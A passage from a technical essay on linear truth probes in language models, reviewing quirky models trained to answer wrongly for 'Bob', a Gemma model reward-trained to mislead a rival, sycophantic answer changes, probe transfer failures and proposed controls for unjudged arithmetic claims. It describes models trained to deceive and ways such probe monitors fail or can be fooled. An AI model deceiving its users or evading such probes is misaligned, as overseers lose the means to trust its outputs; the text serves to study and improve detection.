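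Lu studied the opposite case, in which the probe's output matches the model's judgement rather than the facts. He had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, he picked one of each, asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept only the confident judgements. He then compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it accepted.

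In all eight tests of transfer between mathematics and films, a direction trained only on right and wrong labels ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs for this reversed order between 0.567 and 0.874. The truth direction still failed to transfer after it was separated from the direction for the model's judgement. When Lu moved it from one subject to the other, its AUROC for correctness was between 0.167 and 0.441, while the judgement direction's AUROC for the model's judgement was between 0.572 and 0.928. The pattern remained after controlling for the length and probability of the answers.

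These results give serious reason for caution about correctness probes, but a model with a single estimate would produce much the same pattern. If the hidden state holds the model's best guess and the later judgement repeats it, then selecting cases where the judgement is wrong also selects cases where the guess is wrong. Lu therefore limits his claim to the studied models and subsets, and he doesn't estimate how common such conflicts are in ordinary output.

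*Not One Belief* also reports that, in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's. Where the two models disagreed, the probes on the model's own states still did clearly better, so they don't rely only on which questions are generally hard. But the extra information could just as easily be the model's leaning towards one answer as its knowledge of the right one. The same doubt applies to probes read just before a model gives its verdict on its own code.

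### Alice and Bob

To separate truth from the model's answer, a researcher needs a model that has the right answer but outputs a different one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to do this on cue.

They wrote 12 sets of questions, each question with two possible answers. Five sets cover arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, and addition modulo 113. The others are about cities, books, school science, product reviews, and whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Each set has both correct labels and labels from a faulty rule. For addition, the faulty rule accepts a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one.

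For example, 4,213 + 2,854 is 7,067. The prompt gives the equation with a result, followed by a name. When the result is 7,067, the model learns to answer "True" if the name is Alice and "False" if it is Bob. When the result is 8,067, it learns to answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. When the result is 7,467, the answer is "False" for both names, so such claims don't help to show whether the probe reads truth or the model's output.

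Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each set separately, which gave 96 fine-tuned models. Six of the original eight were Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The fine-tuning made only small additions to the models' weights.

The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of a set) and tested them on Bob's hard ones (the hardest quarter). Mallen and colleagues point out that the correct answer and the model's output agree on Alice's questions, so the training doesn't determine which of the two the probe will follow. The two differ on Bob's questions, where a probe for truth should still rank true claims higher, while a probe for the output should switch to Bob's labels.

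### How much of the gap the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's performance each probe recovers. Their formula has the same form as Garg's share recovered, $(\text{AUROC} - \text{floor})/(\text{ceiling} - \text{floor})$, but with a different floor and ceiling.

One probe is trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer when Bob's name is in the prompt, and its AUROC against the truth is the floor. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels at the last layer when Alice's name is in the prompt. A value of 0 means the tested probe does no better than the one that predicts Bob's answers, and 1 means it does as well as a probe reading Alice's answers on questions of the same difficulty.

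The best method on average was a logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, with the two hidden states concatenated. Its AUROC was 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. When the researchers trained and tested it on questions of all difficulties, it recovered 89%. The next table gives the results for this method and CCS on the arithmetic sets.

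| Set | Best method | CCS, Alice's easy questions | CCS, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Subtraction | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Addition with remainders | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Squaring | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Average, including other subjects | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The share of the gap recovered can make a method's ranking look better or worse than it is. The models barely knew the answers for addition with remainders, where the floor is 0.48 and the ceiling only 0.60, so recovering 73% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.57. For subtraction, the floor is 0.37 and the ceiling 0.90, so recovering 49% means an AUROC of about 0.63. The share becomes unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. On questions about capital cities they are 0.89 and 0.93, and the best method's share was −103% even though its AUROC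 was about 0.85, a decent score.

The results in the CCS columns are discouraging for methods without labels. These methods are attractive because researchers can train them on questions nobody can answer, but CCS did much worse when Mallen and colleagues trained it on everything, including Bob's questions and the hard ones. A second unsupervised method fell from 0.54 to 0.36. Perhaps the wider mixture made some other property stand out more than truth, such as the named person's answer, as happened when Farquhar and colleagues added the opinionated expert to their prompts. The one advantage of unsupervised probes was that those that worked well on Alice's questions nearly always worked on Bob's too, whereas some supervised probes with excellent scores for Alice switched to Bob's answers.

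### Middle layers and late layers

The supervised probes that switched came from later layers. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually kept reporting the correct answer for Bob. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where the probe's score on questions like its training data exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. This rule needs no examples of wrong output, so researchers could also apply it to an ordinary truth probe.

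The later layers still contain the correct answer. A probe trained on Bob's hidden states with correct labels recovered 98% of the gap. A probe trained only on Alice's questions may learn the wrong direction.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced an extreme case with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, a situation he calls "perfect aliasing". With a rival they are opposites, so any probe trained on allies must satisfy

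$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

when he tests it on rivals. This follows from the labels alone. A truth score of 0.1 and an output score of 0.9 are the same result under two names.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it misled the rival in every test. On rival trials, a last-layer probe trained only on allies then had an AUROC for truth of 0.006, while one trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the bit is in the prompt, so it may have read a stored copy of the input. Still, anyone with only the first probe's last-layer result might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth, even though the first probe ranked the rival trials perfectly at earlier layers.

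In a version closer to computed claims, the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might state that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive, a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4. The middle layers are therefore safe to use only if the model has finished its calculation by then. Long arithmetic may leave few or no layers between the one where the truth becomes readable and those where the probe mostly reads the model's output.

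### What has changed since the first experiments

In the original data, every correct example carried the name Alice and every faulty one the name Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained detectors on Alice's easy questions to flag anything unusual, and these picked out Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the names made this task too easy, since a detector could succeed by noticing that the name had changed.

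Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on unseen names, which made most tasks harder. Results varied by model, with one method averaging 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic was generally easier than other subjects. Some models did not learn the faulty rule on every set. Llama 3.1 8B failed on three sets and Mistral on two, one of which was addition with remainders, so anyone who reuses the design has to check that the model answers differently for Bob.

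Recognising a name can't explain the truth probes' success in the same way, because it doesn't help a probe rank a true claim above a false one when both carry Bob's name. Using several names per role would still be better, because a probe might depend on some quirk of "Alice".

Von Klinski and colleagues changed the model's output through prompting, not by changing its weights. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly by default, then had it play characters who contradict those answers, such as a flat-earther. This selects for knowledge without making the output match the truth in the test. In this setup, true answers always came with the assistant prompt and false ones with the character prompt, so a probe could have read the label from the prompt. When the researchers put both answers under the character's prompt, many of the eight probes they tested failed. They also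 wrote arithmetic items in which a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without being told to say so. Every earlier probe failed this test, one on compliance, or one on how likely the answer is.

### Limits of trained-in errors

Bob's arithmetic errors are unusually favourable to a truth probe. To decide whether 8,067 is the true sum with its first digit raised, the model more or less has to work out the true sum. A person who believes a myth, or a model that has never learned to multiply, gets the answer wrong without first working out the right one. Some of the other sets avoid this problem. When asked whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it lies east of Greenwich, which takes no knowledge of the right answer. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap there, so the result doesn't depend entirely on rules that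 build on the truth.

The fine-tuning may also make the task easier. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes five models trained to give wrong answers. After this training, the AUROC of probes that separate the honest from the dishonest condition rose by 0.162 to 0.275. The researchers can't tell whether the training strengthened a representation of honesty or merely left traces that a probe can detect. Similarly, the contrast between Alice and Bob in the quirky models may be cleaner than any contrast in an ordinary model.

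Bob is also a poor stand-in for human opinion, because he follows one rule per model and the prompt names him. Information about what people in general would say about a statement is spread over the whole training text and may influence the hidden states even when the prompt mentions nobody. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a model keeps every person's knowledge available in every context. They also describe a worse case that their experiments don't cover, in which a model always uses a process that doesn't track truth but gives the right answer wherever people can check. Alice's easy questions would then train the probe on the wrong process. The human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues is an example.

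Difficulty is another weak point. For sums, Mallen and colleagues measured it by the size of the smaller number, so 5,000 + 4,000 counts as harder than 9,998 + 3, although only the second requires carrying. Their difficulty measures predicted the models' performance in most sets, but only modestly. Even the hard questions were easy for people, since the factors in the multiplications never exceeded 999. When Alice and Bob disagree, their results differ only in the first digit, so a rough estimate is enough to tell 7,067 from 8,067. The experiments are good evidence that a probe can report the correct answer when the model outputs a different one, but they hardly test whether it could do so when a rough estimate isn't enough.

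### Using the design on unjudged claims

Mallen and colleagues didn't use questions that human experts find hard. They write that such experiments aren't practical because "we would have no source of ground truth against which to measure progress." That is correct for much of what people want to ask an advanced model, such as whether a plan is safe, but not for arithmetic, where the researchers calculated their labels and could have done so just as reliably for eight-digit numbers. The obstacle to using longer numbers was the models' ability. The researchers suggested moving to language models trained for mathematics, since theirs produced nothing that people would find hard to evaluate.

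The two approaches can be combined if the model can add eight-digit numbers directly. A researcher would choose sums that the model judges correctly under a neutral prompt, then teach it that Bob accepts the true sum plus 990 and rejects the true sum. This false result passes the common quick checks, unlike one with a different first digit. A probe already trained on ordinary statements would then score matched pairs under both names. The table gives the expected AUROCs for perfect probes.

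| What the probe follows | With Alice's name | With Bob's name |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The model's own answer | 1.0 | 0 |
| What a person would say at a glance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both columns are necessary because a probe that mixes truth and the model's answer in equal parts could score 0.5 with Bob's name, like a probe for human opinion, but would score far above 0.5 with Alice's.

Mallen and colleagues, Johnston and colleagues, and Jayabahu all used much simpler claims than these. Teaching the model Bob's rule also trains it to detect errors of exactly 990, so a probe might succeed on a distinction that the model didn't make before the training. To avoid this, the researcher could train with one set of errors and test with another, or describe Bob's rule in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, if the model can follow such an instruction without writing out its working.

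## Unusual surface forms

Teaching a model to answer wrongly under Bob's name is useful only if the truth probe works on eight-digit sums, and it may not. Researchers train the probe on the model's hidden states for sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a line of digits, a program or a list of chess moves looks very different from those sentences. The probe could therefore fail on unjudged claims because of their surface form, even if it tracks truth and the model knows the answers. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a probe's training data and its test data.

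### Three effects on the scores

Suppose that a probe's score for a claim is

$$S = a + bT + cF + \text{noise}$$

where $T$ is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and $F$ is some other feature, such as the length of the text or how improbable it is. The number $a$ is a level that all claims share, while $b$ and $c$ determine how strongly the score responds to truth and to the other feature. In this toy example, $F$ has an average of 0 and is unrelated to truth, and both $F$ and the noise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On ordinary statements, $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and the cut-off is 0.

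| Effect of the new surface form | Accuracy with the old cut-off | AUROC | Matched pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.92 | 92% |
| All scores rise ($a = 3$) | 51% | 0.92 | 92% |
| The response to truth halves ($b = 0.5$) | 69% | 0.76 | 76% |
| The response to truth disappears ($b = 0$) | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Another feature takes over ($c = 3$) | 62% | 0.67 | 92% |

In the second row, only the cut-off is wrong, which doesn't affect a test that uses AUROC. The chat-format test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* had a similar problem.

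The probe's response to truth can shrink for two reasons. In the new kind of text, the model may represent truth along a direction that the probe's weights no longer match, or it may not represent truth in any form a linear probe can read. To tell these apart, a researcher can train a second probe on labelled claims of the new kind. If the second probe does well, the direction has rotated. Jayabahu made a similar comparison when a probe trained on allies seemed to show that the model had lost the secret bit. A large enough rotation makes $b$ negative, and the original probe then tends to rank false claims above true ones.

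The last row assumes that both claims in a matched pair have the same value of $F$, so $F$ cancels out. This holds for the length of the factors, but features of the stated result, such as how many digits it repeats, can differ within a pair and add noise.

### Truth becomes harder to read in unfamiliar text

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how well probes separate true and false statements as the text becomes less familiar. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and altered the statements in four datasets while trying to keep the content intact. Some versions had one to five random typos, and others had stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters. They also reordered clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated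 them, which reverses the labels.

As a measure of unfamiliarity, they used perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. OLMo's training data is public, so Haller and colleagues could check the measure there. Altered versions with a higher perplexity did tend to contain sequences of tokens that were rarer in the training data (the correlation was −0.69).

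They trained new probes on each altered dataset. A drop in AUROC therefore means that truth became harder to read, at least in the layer they used, which they had chosen using the original statements. The drop can't come from applying probes trained on the original statements to the altered ones.

On simple true and false statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. The model's own judgement, measured by the probability it gave to "correct" when asked about the statement, declined faster. When Haller and colleagues kept only exam questions that the model normally answers correctly, the AUROC was higher at every stage but fell at about the same rate. So even when a model can answer a question correctly, it may not represent the answer in a way that a probe can read if the claim is written in an unusual form.

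Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline, and Gemma 3 4B hardly declined at all. The researchers summarise each decline as a standardised slope, which on the simple statements was −1.53 for Llama and −0.07 for Gemma. A fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't be below −1, so these numbers are safer for comparing models than for predicting an AUROC. For several datasets, the linear probe on Gemma had a slope of 0.00 with an error of 0.00. This may mean that the probe never learned anything, since a probe that starts at chance can't fall much further. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for a similar reason.

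Perplexity doesn't transfer well to numbers, so it doesn't establish that truth must be very hard to read in long products. A string of random digits has a perplexity of 10 if each digit is one token and the model can't predict any of them. That is within the range of the exam topics in the study, which had average perplexities between about 5 and 21. If each token holds three digits, the same string has a perplexity of about 1,000.

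The mathematics topics also show that familiar text can be hard for a probe. The table gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B on unaltered questions with four possible answers.

| Topic | Perplexity | Model's accuracy | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 6.5 | 33% | 0.52 |
| High school mathematics | 6.7 | 42% | 0.59 |
| Elementary mathematics | 9.3 | 49% | 0.70 |
| Marketing | 15.4 | 90% | 0.91 |

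The college questions have the most predictable text of the four, but the model answers them only a little better than guessing. The probe's poor score on them is probably due more to the model's lack of knowledge than to surface form. Translation didn't measurably raise perplexity, but it lowered the AUROC more than the other changes would suggest.

These alterations are a limited guide to unjudged claims. A typo in "Paris" leaves a recognisable word, although several typos in a short sentence may destroy some of its content. But a typo in 7,384,519 produces a different number, which usually changes the claim's truth value. Long arithmetic is unusual text even when it is free of typos, and this experiment doesn't show whether it behaves more like a sentence with typos or more like a translation.

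### Do truth directions carry over?

A truth probe for unjudged claims also has to work without retraining, which is a harder test than the one Haller and colleagues ran. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested such transfer between seven question datasets and found that it mostly failed. Three models with up to 8 billion parameters answered general-knowledge questions, biology questions, questions about a passage, and two kinds of mathematical word problem. Another model judged whether each answer was right, and the researchers trained a linear probe for each dataset to predict that judgment from a hidden state at the end of the answer.

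Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred fairly well between sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to and from mathematics. The probes' directions usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a plot of the hidden states, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. Training on the other six tasks didn't close the gap on the seventh, and neither did replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks.

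The cut-offs also carried over badly to new tasks. With the default cut-off, probes trained on six tasks accepted an average of 34% of the wrong answers on the seventh, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method of setting the cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

In the same month, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reported much better transfer. It trained probes on simple statements about six topics, including animals, cities and chemical symbols. On Llama 3.1 8B, these probes ranked right answers above wrong ones on exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, they did better than probes trained on other exam questions. The paper also used one probe to filter the model's trivia answers, 55% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that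 only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they define success differently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, whereas Azizian and colleagues compare the transferred probe with one trained on the target task. If a transferred probe scores 0.70 and a probe trained on the task scores 0.85, the first study would count the transfer as a success and the second would count it as a failure. The first study's standard is the relevant one for unjudged claims, as long as the score is reliably above chance, because the aim is to find out whether the probe responds to truth at all.

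The labels are probably the more important difference. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained its probes on statements that other people had written and labelled. Azizian and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the model's own answer was right. A model presumably gives the answer it rates most likely, so its right and wrong answers may differ mainly in how difficult the question was. The source of difficulty varies by task, and might be the obscurity of a name in trivia or the number of steps in a word problem. The probes for program correctness had the same weakness, since they mostly recognised hard problems. A matched pair of products has the same factors and difficulty, so this kind of failure is fairly weak evidence of how a truth probe would rank the pair.

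Azizian and colleagues also used later layers, where a probe is more likely to pick up the model's output. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked for four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models may therefore have a more consistent truth direction, although the same 70B model declined the most in the tests by Haller and colleagues.

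### Low cosine similarity is weak evidence

More recent work has also found directions that are nearly at right angles. Armstrong and colleagues compared directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models, and no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31. But one of the models Azizian and colleagues used has hidden states with 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of only about 0.017. A value of 0.3 is therefore very large for two unrelated directions, although it is small for two versions of the same direction.

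Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out a further problem. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights along the second kind barely affect its scores. Take two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.92, so they seem almost opposite. If the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, however, both probes rank statements in nearly the same way. Ying and colleagues therefore use a similarity that takes the variation into account:

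$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number in the hidden states varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example, this similarity is 0.995. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

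The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe for that data will also do well. The formula is still a useful check for a researcher with computed labels, who can train a second probe on products and measure how closely its scores agree with the original's.

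Ying and colleagues tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But they did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise, and when the prompt asked for dishonest statements. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of both.

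But joint training could also succeed without a shared truth direction. If truth lies along one coordinate in task A and another in task B, a probe with equal weights on both can rank the statements in each task correctly. Azizian and colleagues found something similar. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did almost as well as the separate probes, and so did a probe made by adding up the separate probes' weights. They took this as evidence that the directions hardly overlap.

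This explanation can't account for good transfer to a kind of statement absent from training, so the transfer among the five kinds in Ying and colleagues' study is better evidence of a shared direction than the joint probe is. None of the five includes long calculations, so it is unknown whether the shared direction extends to them.

### When another feature stands out more

In early 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested what happens when a feature unrelated to truth stands out (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*). They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, followed by the claim that the first solution was more correct. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In two other versions, they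 altered a randomly chosen solution, adding extra punctuation in one and rewriting it in the past or future tense in the other.

They compared ways of prompting the model against CCS and other probes, including one trained only on Marks and Tegmark's sentences about which of two numbers is larger. Adding an opinion attributed to a professor lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the changed tense. The effect seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model, and an expert's opinion evidently matters more than punctuation.

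Mixing very different texts can itself make a method fail. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues combined mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Some methods ranked the solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none scored them much more extremely than the opinions. CCS largely separated the solutions from the opinions. If it were trained on a mixture of city sentences and long products, it could easily learn to distinguish sentences from equations.

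The probe trained only on number comparisons was also tested on telling harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 on the 8B version. Ten lines of commands look nothing like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so an unusual surface form doesn't always make a probe fail. However, the prompt asked whether the commands were suspicious, and the probe compared the hidden states for the answers "Yes" and "No". It may therefore have read the model's own answer, as probes placed after an instruction to assess a statement may also do.

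### Why a pass is stronger evidence than a failure

If the pairs are well matched, distribution shift can hide a truth signal in the hidden states but can't make a probe appear to find one that isn't there. By the same reasoning as for the AUROC, a probe with any weights ranks only half the pairs correctly if nothing in the hidden states distinguishes true claims from false ones. This holds even if the shift changes the level of the scores, rotates the truth direction or makes the probe respond to length.

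A failed test is therefore much weaker evidence than a passed one. Suppose a probe that tracks truth has a 30% chance of passing, because ignorance or an unusual surface form often hides the signal, and a probe that tracks human verdicts has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a researcher starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the probe tracks truth from 50% to 86%, while a failure lowers it only to 42%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever even a good probe usually fails.

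Very small effects are an exception. Even if the model represents the truth of products along an entirely separate direction, the probe's old direction will overlap with it slightly by accident, and the overlap is as likely to be positive as negative. With thousands of pairs, an accidental score of 0.53 can be statistically reliable. Comparing the probe with many random directions guards against this, since their accidental overlaps should be about as large.

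Improbable text is a more serious challenge to the argument. False claims are often less probable than true ones, and a probe that responded little to improbability in sentences about cities might respond strongly to it in lines of digits. If the pairs are badly matched, this shift can let the probe pass. For example, the false version of a claim about a program might give an output that the program could never print. The model may assign this output a low probability without working out what the program does, and a probe that tracks improbability would then rank the pair correctly. Without the shift, the probe might not have responded to this cue. The argument therefore holds only if the pairs are well matched, and a researcher can't use it to justify leaving a cue unmatched because it "shouldn't matter" to a truth probe.

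With well-matched pairs, improbability can separate true claims from false ones only if the model has computed at least part of the answer. The error of 1,980 in the earlier product changes three digits. Suppose the model assigns each correct digit a 30% probability and divides the other 70% equally among the nine wrong digits. If the digits were independent, the true result would be about 57 times as probable as the false one. If the model had no information about these digits, both results would be equally probable on average.

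So a probe that responds only to improbability could pass a well-matched test. Passing would still show that the model had calculated something that no quick check reveals, but the probe would be detecting that the model found the stated number improbable, rather than that the claim was false. The two usually coincide in arithmetic, because the number the model finds most probable is its own answer.

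To tell falsehood from improbability, a researcher needs false results that the model gives a higher probability than the true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by putting examples in the prompt that made the model more likely to answer the next question wrongly. For long sums, a researcher could show several equations whose results are all 990 too large, followed by one equation to test. The researcher would first have to check that the model follows the pattern and gives the wrong result a higher probability than the correct one. If it does, a probe for truth should still score the correct sum higher, while a probe that treats improbable results as false should score the wrong one higher.

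### Controls

The cheapest control is a set of easy claims in the same form as the hard ones. If a probe trained on city sentences can't tell 37 + 15 = 52 from 37 + 15 = 62, its failure on eight-digit sums shows nothing about whether it tracks truth or human verdict. People can judge the small sums, so a probe for human verdict should pass this control as well. Combining it with a second probe trained on the long claims helps to locate a failure:

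| City probe on small equations | City probe on long claims | New probe on long claims | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | Good | The truth direction is different in equations |
| Good | Chance | Good | The direction changes with length, or the city probe follows human verdict |
| Good | Chance | Chance | The model doesn't know the answers or doesn't represent them readably |
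| Good | Good | Good | The surface form is no obstacle |

Only the second row could support the human-verdict reading, and it isn't enough on its own. The new probe is only for diagnosis.

Testing a probe on sums of increasingly large numbers shows where it starts to fail. The researcher begins with two-digit numbers, then moves to three-digit numbers and so on, measuring at each step the share $k$ of sums that the model knows. If the probe is 95% accurate on known sums and 50% accurate on the rest, its expected accuracy is $0.5 + 0.45k$. The observed accuracies below are invented.

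| Digits in each number | Share known ($k$) | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 85% | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 70% | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Here the probe's accuracy falls much faster than the model's knowledge does, so ignorance can't be the main cause. The drop between three and four digits might come from how the model splits numbers into tokens, since a model that stores up to three digits in a token needs a second token for a four-digit number. If the observed accuracies roughly matched the expected ones, there would be little reason to blame the surface form.

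Sums with longer numbers are usually harder. A sum such as 40,000,037 + 20,000,015 = 60,000,052 separates length from difficulty, because each number has eight digits but the sum is about as easy as 37 + 15. If the probe works on these sums and fails on random eight-digit sums, length alone doesn't explain the failure. The many zeros also make these sums look unusual, so a failure on them is harder to interpret than a success.

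The researcher can also state the same claim in different forms. "7,438 × 2,961 = 22,023,918" and "The product of 7,438 and 2,961 is 22,023,918" require the same calculation, but the second looks more like the training data. If the probe does much better on the sentence and the model's own answers are equally good in both forms, the equation's form is causing the difference. Writing the numbers in words changes the form further, but the words for an eight-digit number are themselves unusual text, and the model may calculate worse with them. The translations in Haller and colleagues' study showed that text that looks natural to the model isn't necessarily easy for a probe.

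Training a probe on several unusual forms and testing it on another checks whether it has learned anything the forms share. For example, the training data could combine city sentences with small sums, the outputs of two-line programs and claims about where a chess piece stands, while the test uses long products. People can judge all the training claims but haven't judged the products, so the test still separates truth from human judgment. Leaving all equations out of the training data, including the small sums, makes the test stricter. This design guards against a probe that only combines unrelated directions, which joint training can produce, but it tests a new probe. If the new probe passes, a truth direction that covers products exists, but the original city probe may not have found it.

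Finally, the researcher can report the model's text probability next to the probe's score. This probability should cover only the digits of the stated result, because the factors are the same in both claims and would dilute the difference. If the true result is the more probable one in 80% of pairs and the probe also ranks 80% correctly, the probe may only be measuring text probability. The informative pairs are those in which the false result is more probable, because probability would not easily explain a probe score well above 50% on them. A low score on these pairs is as hard to interpret as a low score on any other claims that the model gets wrong.

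## What success would show about representing truth

If a probe trained on sentences about cities correctly ranks matched pairs of unjudged claims, with every control in place, then something in the hidden state differs between true and false claims, and the probe's direction captures that difference. But a state can correlate with a fact without representing it. The number of rings in a tree stump correlates with the tree's age, but the tree can't be mistaken about its age the way a thought can, because a thought represents the world as being a certain way whether or not it is that way. Philosophers call what a state represents its content.

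Here the state is a high value along the probe's direction, or a "high state" for short. Its content might be that the claim is true, that people would call it true, or something else that correlates with both.

### Information and the disjunction problem

Informational theories of content try to explain representation by correlation. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential version in 1981. As Cohen explains in *Information and Content*, a signal $r$ carries the information that $p$ on Dretske's definition if

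$$P(p \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(p \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. The connection must also hold in counterfactual cases. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 20 degrees, because warming only the room next door wouldn't change the reading.

No real probe is likely to meet the first condition. Even if a probe made no mistakes on 2,000 claims, that would show only that its error rate is probably below about 0.15%. A weaker theory could require only that a high state makes $p$ more probable, and a good probe can satisfy that requirement.

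Correlation alone doesn't settle what a state represents. Suppose dogs cause a certain brain state, and so do foxes in dim light. We want to say the state means "dog" and the fox case is a mistake. But we could equally say it means "dog or fox", and then there is no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1984 discussion made this famous as the disjunction problem.

The same problem arises with truth and human verdict. A state that correlates with both could represent truth, human verdict, or "truth or human verdict". The table shows when each possible content would apply.

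| Claim | "True" | "Called true" | "True or called true" | "True and called true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct unjudged product | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Popular misconception | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| False unjudged product | No | No | No | No |

If the state is high for correct unjudged products and low for false ones, it carries information about their truth. Since nobody has judged these products, the state can't reflect what people have called true. The result therefore favors "true" over "called true" as the description of what the state represents, and it also rules out "true and called true".

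However, this test can't rule out the content "true or called true", because the correct product satisfies it by being true. Only a false claim that people call true can rule it out, so the researcher still needs the test on misconceptions. Even together, the two tests can't rule out "true or accepted by educated people", because educated people reject the usual misconceptions. That content looks contrived, but the definition of information gives no reason to reject it for that.

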